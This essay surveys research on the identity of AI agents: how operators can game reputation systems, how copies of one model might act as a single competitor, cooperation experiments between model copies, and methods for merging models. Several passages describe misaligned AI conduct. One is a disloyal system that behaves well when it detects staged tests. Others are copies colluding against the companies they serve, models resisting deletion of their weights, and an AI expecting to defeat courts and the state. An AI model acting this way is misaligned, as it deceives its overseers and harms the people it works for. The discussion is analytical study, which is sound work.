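Cooperation of this kind doesn't require the same two parties to meet again. An agent helps a stranger because others who hear about it will later help the agent. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's condition that such cooperation can last only if the chance of knowing another agent's reputation exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the recipient. If helping costs 1 and brings the recipient 4, that chance must exceed 25%. Suppose agents can look up a reputation 40% of the time, but half of the records describe a system that has since changed. Agents then know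 the current system's reputation only 20% of the time, which is too low for cooperation to last.

Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents don't meet the conditions for a working reputation system. Such a system needs lasting identities, past behaviour that predicts future behaviour, and penalties that matter to whoever receives them. An agent's operator can replace its model, instructions, tools or memory while keeping its name. A short prompt can change how it behaves, and erasing its memory removes whatever it learned from a penalty. An operator can also replace an agent that has a bad reputation with an identical new one in seconds.

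The paper describes three ways an operator can exploit this. An operator can build a good record with one model and switch to another under the same name. It can abandon a bad name and start again under a new one. It can also copy a trusted agent, modify the copy and benefit from its resemblance to the original.

An agent's record could mislead its partners if its model changes but its name doesn't. In Affonso's results, GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50% of its choices in the prisoner's dilemma and GPT-5 Mini in only 6%. If a company upgraded its negotiating agent from one to the other, its partners would go on trusting a record that no longer described the agent. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8% to 57% over several generations, so an old record can also make an agent look less cooperative than it is.

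If a cheat can return under a new identity, other agents have to either treat all newcomers with suspicion, which makes it hard for honest ones to start trading, or let cheats back in. An operator can also create thousands of false identities that vouch for one another, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Hu and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that no useful reputation system can prevent this if it treats all identities alike. A fraudulent agent could also complete thousands of small deals honestly within hours, then cheat on a large one.

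A deposit makes a new identity costly. Suppose an agent gains 100 by cheating on a deal but forfeits its deposit if the others catch it, which happens 80% of the time. With a deposit of more than 125, cheating loses money on average, even for an agent that can return under a new name. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make false identities uneconomic, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation and doesn't stop an operator from changing what runs behind a name. They propose tying each identity cryptographically to a particular model, prompt, set of tools and memory, so that any change triggers a new evaluation. Someone would still have to decide which changes count, since an agent that keeps notes changes its memory with every task.

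The paper ties reputation too closely to having a body that can suffer. To work, a penalty only has to change what an agent can achieve or what its owner earns. Hu and colleagues answer that a company's reputation rests on people who bear the losses, and that responsibility becomes harder to trace as agents delegate to other agents. That is a serious problem for small, anonymous agents, but much less so for the largest competitors, because running a leading model takes expensive hardware that somebody owns.

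Copying can make behaviour easier to predict. Ten instances with the same weights and instructions should behave more alike than ten employees of one company, so a partner that has tested one knows a good deal about the others. This helps only if the partner can verify that it is dealing with the same weights and instructions.

### Who should bear the penalty

Arbel and colleagues begin *How to Count AIs* with a story set in 2030. A household's AI agent offers to speed up a slow internet connection and makes seventeen copies of itself. The copies consult agents built on models from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and the others say they stayed within their instructions.

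Arbel and colleagues separate two problems. Thin identification connects an AI system's action to a human, such as its owner or user, whom a court can hold responsible. Thick identification divides AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the agent whose behaviour it should change. They think thin identification alone is not enough, because owners can't foresee or supervise everything that capable agents do.

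The example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates thick identification. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and hand her own property to Betty to keep it safe, so the law has to punish both.

When copies share goals, deleting one of them is a weak punishment if the others can continue its work. Taking the money and computing power they share would affect them all. But outsiders can't easily tell which systems share goals, because agents built on different models may work closely together, and two instances of one model may behave alike while pursuing different aims.

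Arbel and colleagues propose to settle the question through property, by having AI agents do business through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued. A digital certificate would identify its actions, and the law would require it to disclose its owners. The AI systems running it would have good reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because others might waste or steal the assets. A-corps that shared control with the wrong systems would run out of money. The survivors should therefore act like single agents with something to lose, even if every model inside them had changed.

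This would give a group of short-lived instances the lasting identity that repeated games require. But an A-corp with few assets has little to fear from a lawsuit, and its managers could move valuable assets elsewhere before cheating, just as Anna gives hers to Betty. Liability also deters only agents that expect the courts to remain in charge. An AI system that believed it could permanently defeat its rivals and the state would care little about damages it did not expect to pay.

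### Negotiating with an opponent that can start again

Being able to return to an earlier state helps an agent when its owner uses it to recover from damage, but it is a weakness when an opponent controls the reset. The opponent then remembers every attempt, while the agent starts each one without knowing about the earlier ones.

Suppose an AI agent sells a machine and will accept any price above a secret minimum somewhere between $0 and $1,000. The buyer can restart the conversation before any deal becomes binding. It offers $500, then restarts and offers $750 if the agent refused or $250 if it accepted. Each attempt halves the range, so after ten attempts the buyer knows the minimum to within a dollar. It then restarts once more and offers just above the minimum, and the agent, which has no memory of the earlier attempts, treats this as the first offer.

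An agent that forgets each betrayal also can't threaten to retaliate. Grim trigger works because the victim of a defection remembers it. Without that memory, a long future gives the agent's opponent no reason to cooperate.

An agent can limit the damage by following a fixed policy. If it always asks for $700 and never explains why, the buyer will learn only the asking price, however often it restarts. The agent loses some sales because it can't make exceptions for buyers whose real limit is $650. It also has to be consistent, which is difficult for language models because their answers usually involve some randomness. If a model accepts a bad offer only 2% of the time, a buyer who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting it accepted at least once.

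The owner can prevent much of this by not letting customers restart conversations, or by keeping a record of earlier attempts outside the model and showing it to each new instance. Neither measure helps if the opponent has its own copy of the weights. Anyone can download Kimi K3, give it the instructions that a competitor's K3 agent probably has, and rehearse a negotiation thousands of times before starting the real one. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same without the owner seeing the rehearsals.

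## Division: when copies act as a single competitor

A ruler can act at a distance only through other people, who have ambitions of their own. A pharaoh who wants to conquer a province has to send a general, who may use his army to take the throne. Even if the general stays loyal, the pharaoh needs officials to run the province, and they may keep the taxes they collect. Beren Millidge uses this example to explain why no ancient empire conquered the world, even though each conquest provided resources for the next. An AI system could send a copy of itself instead of a general, which Millidge thinks might remove the main limit on how large a single competitor can become.

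### What delegation costs

Economists describe the pharaoh's difficulty as a principal-agent problem, in which one party depends on another whose interests differ and whose work it can't fully observe. Companies respond with managers, audits, bonuses and contracts, which cost money and work imperfectly. The losses grow with each layer of management. If each layer carries out 90% of what the layer above intended, three layers deliver 73% of the original intention and six deliver 53%. If copies of one system filled all the posts and each layer achieved 99%, six layers would deliver 94%.

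The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in a 2019 essay that AI would drastically increase economies of scale. Many industries already favor large companies, which can, for example, spread their fixed costs over more customers. But companies eventually stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Dai argued that a company staffed by copies of one AI system, all loyal to the same person, would avoid most of this cost and could grow much larger. Considering efficiency alone, he saw no reason why copies of a single system shouldn't run the whole economy.

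One gain he had in mind comes from merging monopolies that supply each other. Suppose one company makes an essential part, another builds the finished product, and neither has rivals or other costs. Customers buy 12 − P units at price P. If the companies stay separate, the first charges 6 for the part, the second charges 9 for the product, customers buy 3 units, and the two companies earn 27 between them. A merged company would charge 6, sell 6 units and earn 36. The merger is worthwhile as long as the added cost of running a larger company is less than the extra 9.

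Using copies wouldn't solve every problem of size, because part of the pharaoh's difficulty is that he doesn't know what his general knows. If each of 1,000 instances wrote a daily report of 2,000 tokens for all the others, each would have to read about two million tokens a day, twice what fits in Kimi K3's context. Millidge expects AI systems to exchange internal states directly, which would be much faster than writing reports, but each instance would still have limited room for what it received.

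Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a looser kind of group. He calls all the emulations copied from one person a "clan", and expects most emulations to belong to a few hundred clans descended from exceptionally productive people. Members trust each other more than they trust outsiders, and a clan can vouch for its members and discipline those who damage its reputation, which makes delegation easier. But members remain separate agents, and they usually work in teams with members of other clans who have different skills.

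Copying does not guarantee loyalty either. An exact copy of a pharaoh may be the worst general he could send, because the copy also wants to be pharaoh. A group of copies can act as one competitor only if its members put the group's aims ahead of their own positions.

### Why groups that accept deletion might win

Shulman, writing about emulated human brains, argues that competition would favour such members. People work far better at some moments than at others, because they get tired, distracted or bored, and they don't work at all while asleep. The owner of an emulation could save its state regularly, find the moment when it worked best and start a fresh copy from that moment for each short job. The owner would then delete the copy and use the hardware for the next job.

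Suppose an emulation that lives an ordinary life sleeps a third of the time and otherwise works at 60% of its peak. It produces 40% of what it would if it always worked at its peak, so replacing it with a series of fresh copies would multiply its output by 2.5. Shulman expects a similar gain, perhaps severalfold, for jobs that take less than an hour. A longer job might require a copy to study the material first. The owner could then save that copy's state and start many others from it, each doing a small part of the work.

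These gains come only once, but a group that accepts deletion can also keep improving. It could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, base the next generation on the best ones and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery. Most alterations would do harm, so the group would have to delete many failures to find a few successes. If each generation were 5% more productive than the last, the twentieth would be about 2.7 times as productive as the original. Some of the methods might work only on the lineage that developed them, in which case rivals would not benefit from copying them.

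According to Shulman, every copy started from a saved state begins with the same loyalties. The group could examine these copies with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. It could then delete each working copy before experience changed its values. This would give the group any number of workers with known motives, who could cooperate where no court could enforce an agreement.

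Acting as a single competitor would help a group of copies profit from its own improvements. If an improved emulation copied itself as often as it could, the extra workers would drive down the wage and leave little money for further research. Members of a loyal group could agree to make fewer copies and keep the wage high. They wouldn't need patents, and they would be less tempted to sell pirated copies of themselves.

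Finally, copying drives the wage down until it barely covers the rent of the hardware, as with Hanson's contract lawyers. Suppose self-concerned emulations earn $10 per hour on a server, while members of a loyal group earn $12. The group can bid the rent above $10, so the others can no longer afford to run. In a market this competitive, even a modest advantage lets one kind of worker displace the other. Laws could prevent this, but Shulman expects a country with such laws to fall behind one without them.

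Starting every job from a saved state gives no trained model an advantage over the others, because all of them already run that way. Developers also compare many training methods and discard the failures without asking for the models' consent. Market pressure works mainly against lineages that resist these practices, because they would lose business. That pressure depends on close competition, since a company with a popular product or a secure supply of chips can keep a less cooperative model running for years.

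Shulman's argument is stronger for systems that control their own copying. They would have to choose whether to accept deletion, and they would lose hardware if they chose inefficiently. Whether copies would accept deletion depends on their goals.

### Identical copies with conflicting interests

Evolutionary biology gives a simple reason to expect copies to make sacrifices for one another. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour helping a relative if r × b is greater than c, where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their genetic relatedness. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. For selection to favour giving up one offspring, a full sibling must therefore gain more than two, or a first cousin more than eight.

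Exact copies have a relatedness (r) of 1, so selection favours a sacrifice whenever the total benefit exceeds the total cost. The cells of an animal's body fit this prediction, since nearly all of them share a genome and most die without leaving descendants outside the body. Some species of aphid, an insect that can reproduce by cloning, have sterile soldiers that die defending their sisters. Most aphid species also clone themselves but have no soldiers. A relatedness of 1 makes sacrifice easier to evolve, but the benefit still has to exceed the cost.

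Hamilton's rule predicts which dispositions will spread over many generations, not what a particular copy will do. Identical twins have a relatedness of 1 and still compete for jobs and inheritances. Today's models acquired their dispositions from human text and from their developers' training, not from a long history in which copies that helped each other multiplied. The rule also counts only net benefits. If a company can run exactly ten instances and all of them run the same model, an instance that gives up its place to another adds nothing to the lineage.

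Whether two copies conflict depends on whether their goals are about themselves. Suppose two identical copies share a server that is about to lose half its capacity, so only one can continue. If each wants its own run to continue, they conflict even though their goals are worded the same. If both want to cure a disease, they can agree to continue whichever is closer to a cure. The pharaoh's copy is dangerous because when he thinks "I should be pharaoh", he means himself and not the original.

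An agent that foresees this conflict can try to prevent it before dividing. Shulman imagines an emulation that cares only about its own future and is about to become two copies. Because both copies will be its future, it cares about them equally, and it would prefer that each copy do the same. Otherwise they might waste its money fighting over it. Even a selfish emulation would therefore have reason to make its copies less selfish toward each other, if it knew how.

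Whether copies of a present model act as a single competitor depends largely on their instructions. Two law firms can run Kimi K3 on opposite sides of a lawsuit, and each copy will normally argue for its own client, even though the copies have identical weights. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), which discusses whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, makes a parallel distinction in which two systems can have the same "functional self" but remain separate candidates for moral concern.

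### Drift, defection and distrust

Copies that begin with the same outward goal may not keep it, because each instance builds up its own context and notes. One instance may spend a week reading a supplier's arguments and come to favour that supplier. Another may follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. If it saves that instruction to a memory they all share, the others may follow it too.

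Millidge compares a member that puts its own reproduction ahead of the group to a cancer cell. Any one cell is unlikely to become cancerous, but a body has trillions of cells and a single one can start a tumour. Similarly, defection can be likely in a large group of copies even if it is rare in each copy. If a group has 10,000 instances and each has a one in 10,000 chance of defecting on any day, one instance will defect per day on average, and the chance of at least one defection on a given day is 63%. If a single defector and its copies could double in number daily, there would be about a billion of them after a month.

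Shulman's remedy, restarting every copy from a saved state, would work well here. A nightly restart removes the defector before it has doubled once, provided that the defector can't start copies elsewhere or alter the saved state. The restart also erases everything the group's members learned that day. The group can keep their notes to avoid this loss, but a defector can write notes too, so someone has to decide which notes to trust.

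Restarting a system from a saved state doesn't fix a fault in that state. Suppose a company hires ten people, each with an independent 1% chance of being a thief. It has a nearly 10% chance of hiring at least one thief, but almost no chance of hiring ten. If it runs ten copies of a system that has a 1% chance of being disloyal, there is a 99% chance that none of them are disloyal and a 1% chance that all ten are. Using some of the copies to guard the others wouldn't help, because the guards would have the same fault.

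Extensive testing can lower that 1%. Copies have an advantage over employees here, because testing one copy provides evidence about all of them. But a disloyal system can behave well when it recognises that a situation is staged. Its copies will recognise the same situations, so repeating the test on a thousand of them may reveal no more than testing one.

Members can fail to cooperate even if they are all loyal. *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents* treats one agent as a series of instances that all receive the same reward. Each instance acts once and hands over to the next. The essay constructs an agent in which every instance correctly predicts its successors and makes its best choice given that prediction, yet the series does badly. In one example, a man called Dean wants to be productive but doesn't believe he will work hard tomorrow, so he sees no point in going to bed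 early and stays up late every night.

A series of AI instances working on one piece of software could get stuck in the same way. Suppose writing good notes takes an hour and saves the next instance three hours, but only if that instance relies on the notes instead of rechecking everything. If each instance expects its successor to ignore the notes, none will write them, and the group loses two hours at every handover. They all want the software finished, but none gains by being the first to change.

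The essay conjectures that a shared identity could solve this. Each instance would follow a conspicuous rule, such as "we write careful notes and trust them", because it expected the others to follow it too, and it wouldn't need to work out what every successor believed. Copies of one model should find this easier than people do, since each can predict the next by considering what it would do itself. But they will predict cooperation only if they are disposed to cooperate themselves. Copies of a model that usually defects would correctly expect one another to defect.

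### Which unit a model treats as itself

It isn't obvious what an AI system would be protecting if it acted in its own interest. Pando, an aspen stand that grows from a single root system, poses the same problem. A cutting planted in another valley would have Pando's genes but grow its own roots. A branch grafted on from a different aspen would share Pando's root system despite being genetically distinct. Biologists can count individuals by stem, root system or genome, depending on what they want to explain.

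What an AI system identifies with could affect its behaviour. A system that identified with its weights might resist having them deleted but accept the end of a conversation. One that identified with all its running instances together might sacrifice some of them for the good of the group. One that identified with a single conversation would have reason to compete with its own copies.

*Models differ in identity propensities* describes two experiments that tested which of these units models prefer. In the first, the researchers gave 15 models from six companies a description of who they were, then asked them to rate seven possible replacements from −2 to +2. Descriptions that placed the self in the weights or in the character averaged about +0.6, and rewording one of them made almost no difference to its rating. A description built around membership in a research project averaged −0.8, and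 one containing contradictions averaged −1.7. The models were evidently responding to the meaning of the descriptions rather than their wording.

The second experiment offered 13 models six units: the instance, the weights, the collective of all running instances, the lineage, the character, and the whole system with its tools and memory. A seventh description identified the model only as an AI assistant. Models that started from this bare description rated the character highest, at an average of 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and it was the top choice for 11 of the 13. Their ratings of the other units varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the lineage 4.4 but the weights only 2.6. Grok 4.1 gave the character 4.82 and the instance 1.18.

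The collective best fits Shulman's loyal groups, and models' responses to it varied more than their responses to any other unit. GPT-4o rated it 3.36. GPT-5.2 never chose to keep it, even when the researchers had assigned it, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no tolerance for it. The post suggests that newer models may reject it because developers trained them not to adopt strange personas that spread between conversations. If so, this safety measure has also made them less inclined to see themselves as part of a group of copies, at least when asked.

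These preferences are easy to change. Models given any of the six units made keeping it their first choice in 75% to 96% of trials. The unit on offer explained 22% to 55% of the variation in each model's ratings, and the unit already assigned explained 15% to 55%. A company could therefore use a paragraph of instructions to influence whether its instances identify as one system.

A model may prefer to keep a description of itself that doesn't suit it. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* extends the work and finds that models sometimes prefer to keep contradictory descriptions when offered coherent ones. The effect was weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it didn't disappear. A model's ratings also don't necessarily predict its actions. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* cites work by Douglas and colleagues in which how researchers framed a model's identity influenced its behaviour,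 but a model that describes itself as a collective might still refuse to make a major sacrifice for its copies.

### Games against declared copies

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how models behave when they believe they are playing against themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two players each received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. If both players contributed everything, each got 16 points, compared with 10 if both contributed nothing. If one contributed everything and the other nothing, the contributor got 8 and the other got 18.

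Long and Teplica told models in some games that their opponent was "another AI agent", and in others, falsely, that they were playing against themselves. The effect depended on the rest of the instructions. When both players were told to maximise their own points, the false statement made GPT-4o contribute about 3 points more per round and Claude Sonnet 4 about 3.3 more. When both were told to put collective welfare first, it made GPT-4o contribute 2.3 points less and Claude Sonnet 4 0.4 less. Long and Teplica suggest that models pursuing the common good may have become wary of being exploited by an equally capable opponent.

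The effect was fragile. A second study reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models of their opponent each round and no longer asked for their reasoning. The increase under selfish instructions shrank to about 0.1 points for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. A third study used groups of four real copies and told only some of the groups that they were playing themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more when told, while copies of Llama 4 with selfish instructions contributed less and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The players were copies in both conditions, so the third study measures only the effect of being told.

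A model may cooperate with its copy because it cares what happens to the copy, or because it expects the copy to make the same choice. If two copies always choose alike in the prisoner's dilemma, they can only both cooperate, for 3 points each, or both defect, for 1 each. Even a purely selfish agent would cooperate if it accepted this reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether it should. Some think an agent should treat its choice as evidence of what its copy will do, which favors cooperating. Others think it should consider only what its choice causes, in which case defecting is still better.

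The two reasons lead to different behaviour once the copy has moved. Suppose an agent learns that its copy has already cooperated and can't change its choice. Defecting would now earn the agent 5 points instead of 3, so an agent that cooperated only because it expected to be matched should defect. An agent that counts the copy's points as its own still cooperates, because the two get a total of 6 points if it cooperates and 5 if it defects. *Cooperation without kindness or strategy* argues that such an agent isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, because the dilemma requires two players with separate interests.

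Experiments so far suggest that models cooperate with their copies because they expect them to make the same choices, not because they care about them. Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices matched.

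Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models that the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma was anywhere from 0% to 100% similar to them. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

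Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but stopped completely as similarity rose further. It cooperated more steadily when the researchers said which test the similarity score came from. Two copies of GPT-5.4 mini that knew they were identical would therefore both defect and get 1 point each, while two copies of Kimi K2.6 would both cooperate and get 3 each.

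The models' written reasoning supports the selfish explanation. It nearly always covered how to maximise their own points and seldom mentioned the welfare of both players. As similarity rose, up to 96% of the reasoning included the argument that a similar player would reach the same conclusion. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models viewed treating a choice as evidence about similar agents more favourably. If that trend continues, future copies may cooperate more even if they care only about themselves.

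The paper turns this reasoning into a formal condition on b, the probability that one player follows if the other changes its strategy. With the payoffs used here, two cooperating players get 3 points each. A player that switches to defecting gets 1 point if the other follows and 5 if it doesn't, or 5 − 4b on average. Switching therefore lowers its average score if b is greater than 0.5, so cooperation can hold between agents that are far from identical.

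Larger groups have weaker guarantees. For any game in which all players are in the same position, Kundu and colleagues prove that a stable outcome falls short of the best common strategy by at most 1 − b^(n−1) of the range of payoffs, where n is the number of players. If b is 0.99, the possible shortfall is 1% for two players, 9% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Only exact copies, for which b is 1, have no possible shortfall at any group size. In practice, exact copies need the same weights, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Two instances with different tasks have different instructions, so they are not exact copies. The models also cooperated much less in experiments with more than two players.

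Some models are poor judges of when similarity matters. Of the five models in the second part of the study, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when told that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised such a score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. A rival could exploit this by claiming to be a copy. Cooperation between real copies can also harm the people they work for. If two companies use the same model to negotiate with each other, the instances might agree to terms that suit neither company.

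### The limit on working in parallel

Even perfectly loyal copies have to divide their work. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a team of several Claude Sonnet 4 instances led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90% on the company's own research tests. The work suited a team because the instances could search for different things at the same time. The team also used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so much of the gain came from more computing power.

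*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared teams of agents with single agents that had the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Newer models may coordinate better, but they can't work on a step until the one it depends on is finished.

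In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl described how sequential work limits the speed-up from dividing a job. If a fraction s of a job must happen in sequence and N copies share the rest equally, the job takes s + (1 − s)/N of the original time. Suppose a job takes one copy 100 hours, of which 10 must happen in sequence. Ten copies finish in 10 + 9 = 19 hours, and a hundred copies in 10.9 hours. The job can never take less than 10 hours, however many copies share it, so the speed-up can't exceed tenfold.

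| Share of the job that must happen in sequence | Speed-up with 10 copies | With 100 copies | With 1,000 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

This assumes that coordination takes no time. Suppose instead that every copy adds six minutes to the 100-hour job, because someone has to brief it and check its results. Thirty copies then finish in 16 hours, which is the shortest possible time. A hundred copies take about 21 hours, and a thousand take 110, longer than one copy would need.

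The limit applies to a single job. A system that answers questions from a million customers can use a million instances almost without loss, because the conversations don't depend on each other. Extra copies help much less in a race to finish one project, such as designing a better chip. If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence and coordination takes no time, a competitor with a hundred copies works only 1.7 times as fast as a rival with ten. The rival could overtake it by running its ten copies on hardware twice as fast, since faster hardware also speeds up the part of the work that copies can't share.

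## Merging models: what can be combined and what is lost

Copies that divide a job each learn different things, and pooling that knowledge through written notes is slow. Developers can also merge the models themselves. How well this works depends mainly on how closely the models are related.

### Four ways to combine what models know

Identical copies of a model can share their training updates. After each batch of examples, a program calculates how every weight should change to reduce the model's errors. Suppose four copies train on different examples, and the calculated changes to a weight of 0.50 are +0.04, +0.02, −0.01 and +0.03. The average is +0.02, so every copy sets the weight to 0.52. The copies average the changes to all their weights before training on new examples, so they remain identical, and each has in effect learned from all four sets of examples. Developers already train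 large models this way.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, relies on this method when he argues that digital minds learn better than biological ones. Thousands of identical copies can each study different data and efficiently share what they learn, which he says is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. People can't do this because no two brains have matching connections, so a change that helped one brain would be meaningless in another.

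Hinton's argument holds for copies in training, but it applies less directly to copies at work, which have no updates to share until someone trains the model on their records. An update for all of Kimi K3's weights is about as large as the model itself, so copies that exchange every update need very fast connections. Adding copies also brings diminishing returns, since averaging the updates of 100 copies reduces their random error only to a tenth. Rivals with different weights can't share updates this way at all.

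Copies of one model can also train separately and combine their weights at the end. The simplest method is to average them:

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + ... + θₙ) / n

Here θ₁ stands for all the weights of the first model, θ₂ for those of the second, and so on. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) describe averaging as well established in federated learning, where many devices train copies of one model without sharing their data.

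Task arithmetic instead adds the changes that each specialised version made to a common base, θ₀:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ[(θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀) + ... + (θₙ − θ₀)]

The number λ scales the changes that are added to the base. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.60 in a version trained on mathematics and 0.46 in a version trained on programming. The changes are +0.10 and −0.04, so with λ = 1 the merged weight is 0.56. Averaging gives 0.53, the same as task arithmetic with λ = 1/2. Averaging two versions keeps half of each one's changes, and averaging ten keeps a tenth. A larger λ keeps more of each change but makes the changes interfere more with each other. A refinement, TIES, discards small changes and, where the remaining changes to a weight have opposite signs, keeps only those in the direction with the larger total. In this example, with λ = 1, it would ignore the −0.04 and set the weight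 to 0.60.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without changing the teacher's weights. The two can differ in size and design. A student learns most from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, but two models often divide text into different tokens, so the teacher's probabilities don't line up with the student's tokens. *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion* (2025) proposes a statistical way to match the two. Training on the teacher's finished text avoids the problem, though the student learns less from each answer.

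### Why averaging fails for unrelated models

Two networks can do the same thing with weights that cancel out when combined. For example, a tiny network with two units can compute |x|, the size of a number without its sign. Each unit multiplies x by an input weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. The network then multiplies each unit's output by an output weight of 1 and adds the two together.

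Network A computes |x| by adding the outputs of two units with input weights (1, −1). If x is 3, the units produce 3 and 0, and if x is −3, they produce 0 and 3, so the total is 3 both times. Network B has input weights (−1, 1) and also computes |x|. Averaging the two networks gives input weights (0, 0), so the merged network outputs zero for every x.

Suppose networks A and B do the same work, but B's units are in the opposite order. Reversing the order of B's units makes the networks identical, and averaging them then does no harm. Methods that realign networks before merging extend this idea. Some reorder one network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. Others run both networks on the same inputs and pair the units that respond alike. Even 20 units have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so these methods must find a good match without trying every order.

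Realignment can help only if the two networks have parts that correspond. *From Task-Specific Models to Unified Systems* (2025), a review of merging methods, notes that reordering methods assume the models trained on the same data and differed only in their starting weights and training settings. Rival companies' models seldom meet that condition. The review also mentions the amount of computation required as an obstacle for large models.

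Language models are harder to realign than the |x| networks. Most of them are transformers, whose attention heads control how much each earlier token affects the next one. *A correlation-permutation approach for speech-music encoders model merging* (2025) aligns two transformers trained on different kinds of audio, and has to match whole heads before matching the parts inside them.

Reordering alone isn't enough for attention heads, because a head multiplies two sets of weights together and many different pairs give the same product. One head might have the weights 2 and 3, while its counterpart in another model has −2 and −3. Both pairs multiply to 6, but averaging the two models weight by weight gives 0 and 0, which multiply to 0. The method in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) merges the products first and then splits the result back into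 separate weights.

If two models have different numbers of layers, there is no obvious way to match the layers of one to those of the other. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a few early attempts to merge such models but leaves most of the problem to future research.

Versions trained from the same base usually avoid these difficulties because their units start in the same order and mostly stay in it. A shared base doesn't guarantee a good merge, though. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat, which both descend from Llama 2 but perform much worse when merged. It attributes such failures to differences in how related models split text into tokens and in the details of their design.

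Related models can also become too different to merge well. In language-model experiments reported in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), training specialised models for 2,048 steps instead of 256 raised their average accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9%, but lowered the accuracy of the models merged from them by at least 2.4 points with every merging method tested. A company that keeps specialising its model may therefore gradually lose the option of merging it with related models.

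### How much of each parent's skill survives

Yifei He and colleagues trained specialist models in mathematics, programming, languages other than English, following instructions, and safety, then merged them. The best merging methods kept up to about 80% of the specialists' performance when the base models had 2 to 3 billion weights, and more than 90% when they had 8 to 9 billion. Small models probably do worse because different skills compete for the same weights. Yadav and colleagues had already found that larger models merge better, in tests of models with up to 64 billion weights.

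Merged models generally did worse on the tasks than a single model trained on all of them together, but they kept more of the base model's general knowledge.

A merged model can perform well on average and still lose much of one skill. In *ResMerge*, Sun, Hou and colleagues (2026) merged groups of three specialist models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for good ones. They compared each merged model with the best parent for each skill. In three groups built on Qwen models, their method kept 92% to 98% of the parents' scores on average, but only 82% to 92% on the skill that declined most. In the worst case, the score for using software tools fell from 72% to 59%.

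Merging can also fail almost completely. Sun and colleagues merged three Llama specialists whose average scores were 20% to 22%. One method, which randomly drops many of the specialists' changes to the base model before applying TIES, produced a model that scored 0.4%. Their own method produced one that scored 22.3%, slightly better than any of the three specialists but below the base model's 23.9%.

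Adding more models brings smaller and smaller gains. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They found that the average prediction error follows the formula

L = L_∞ + A / (k + b)

where k is the number of models merged. L_∞ is the error that would remain however many models were added, A is the size of the part that merging can reduce, and b is a small correction. If b is zero, going from one model to five removes 80% of the reducible part, and five more would remove only another 10%. Larger base models had a lower L_∞, so merging more specialists can't make up for a weak base.

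*Why Do More Experts Fail?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the limit on merging to overlap between specialist models. The first few models contribute most of what is new, while later ones largely repeat it and take up more of the limited room in the merged weights. Two leading merging methods stopped improving after about four to six models. One scored 11.8% on a mathematics test with two merged models, 15.8% with four and 15.4% with ten.

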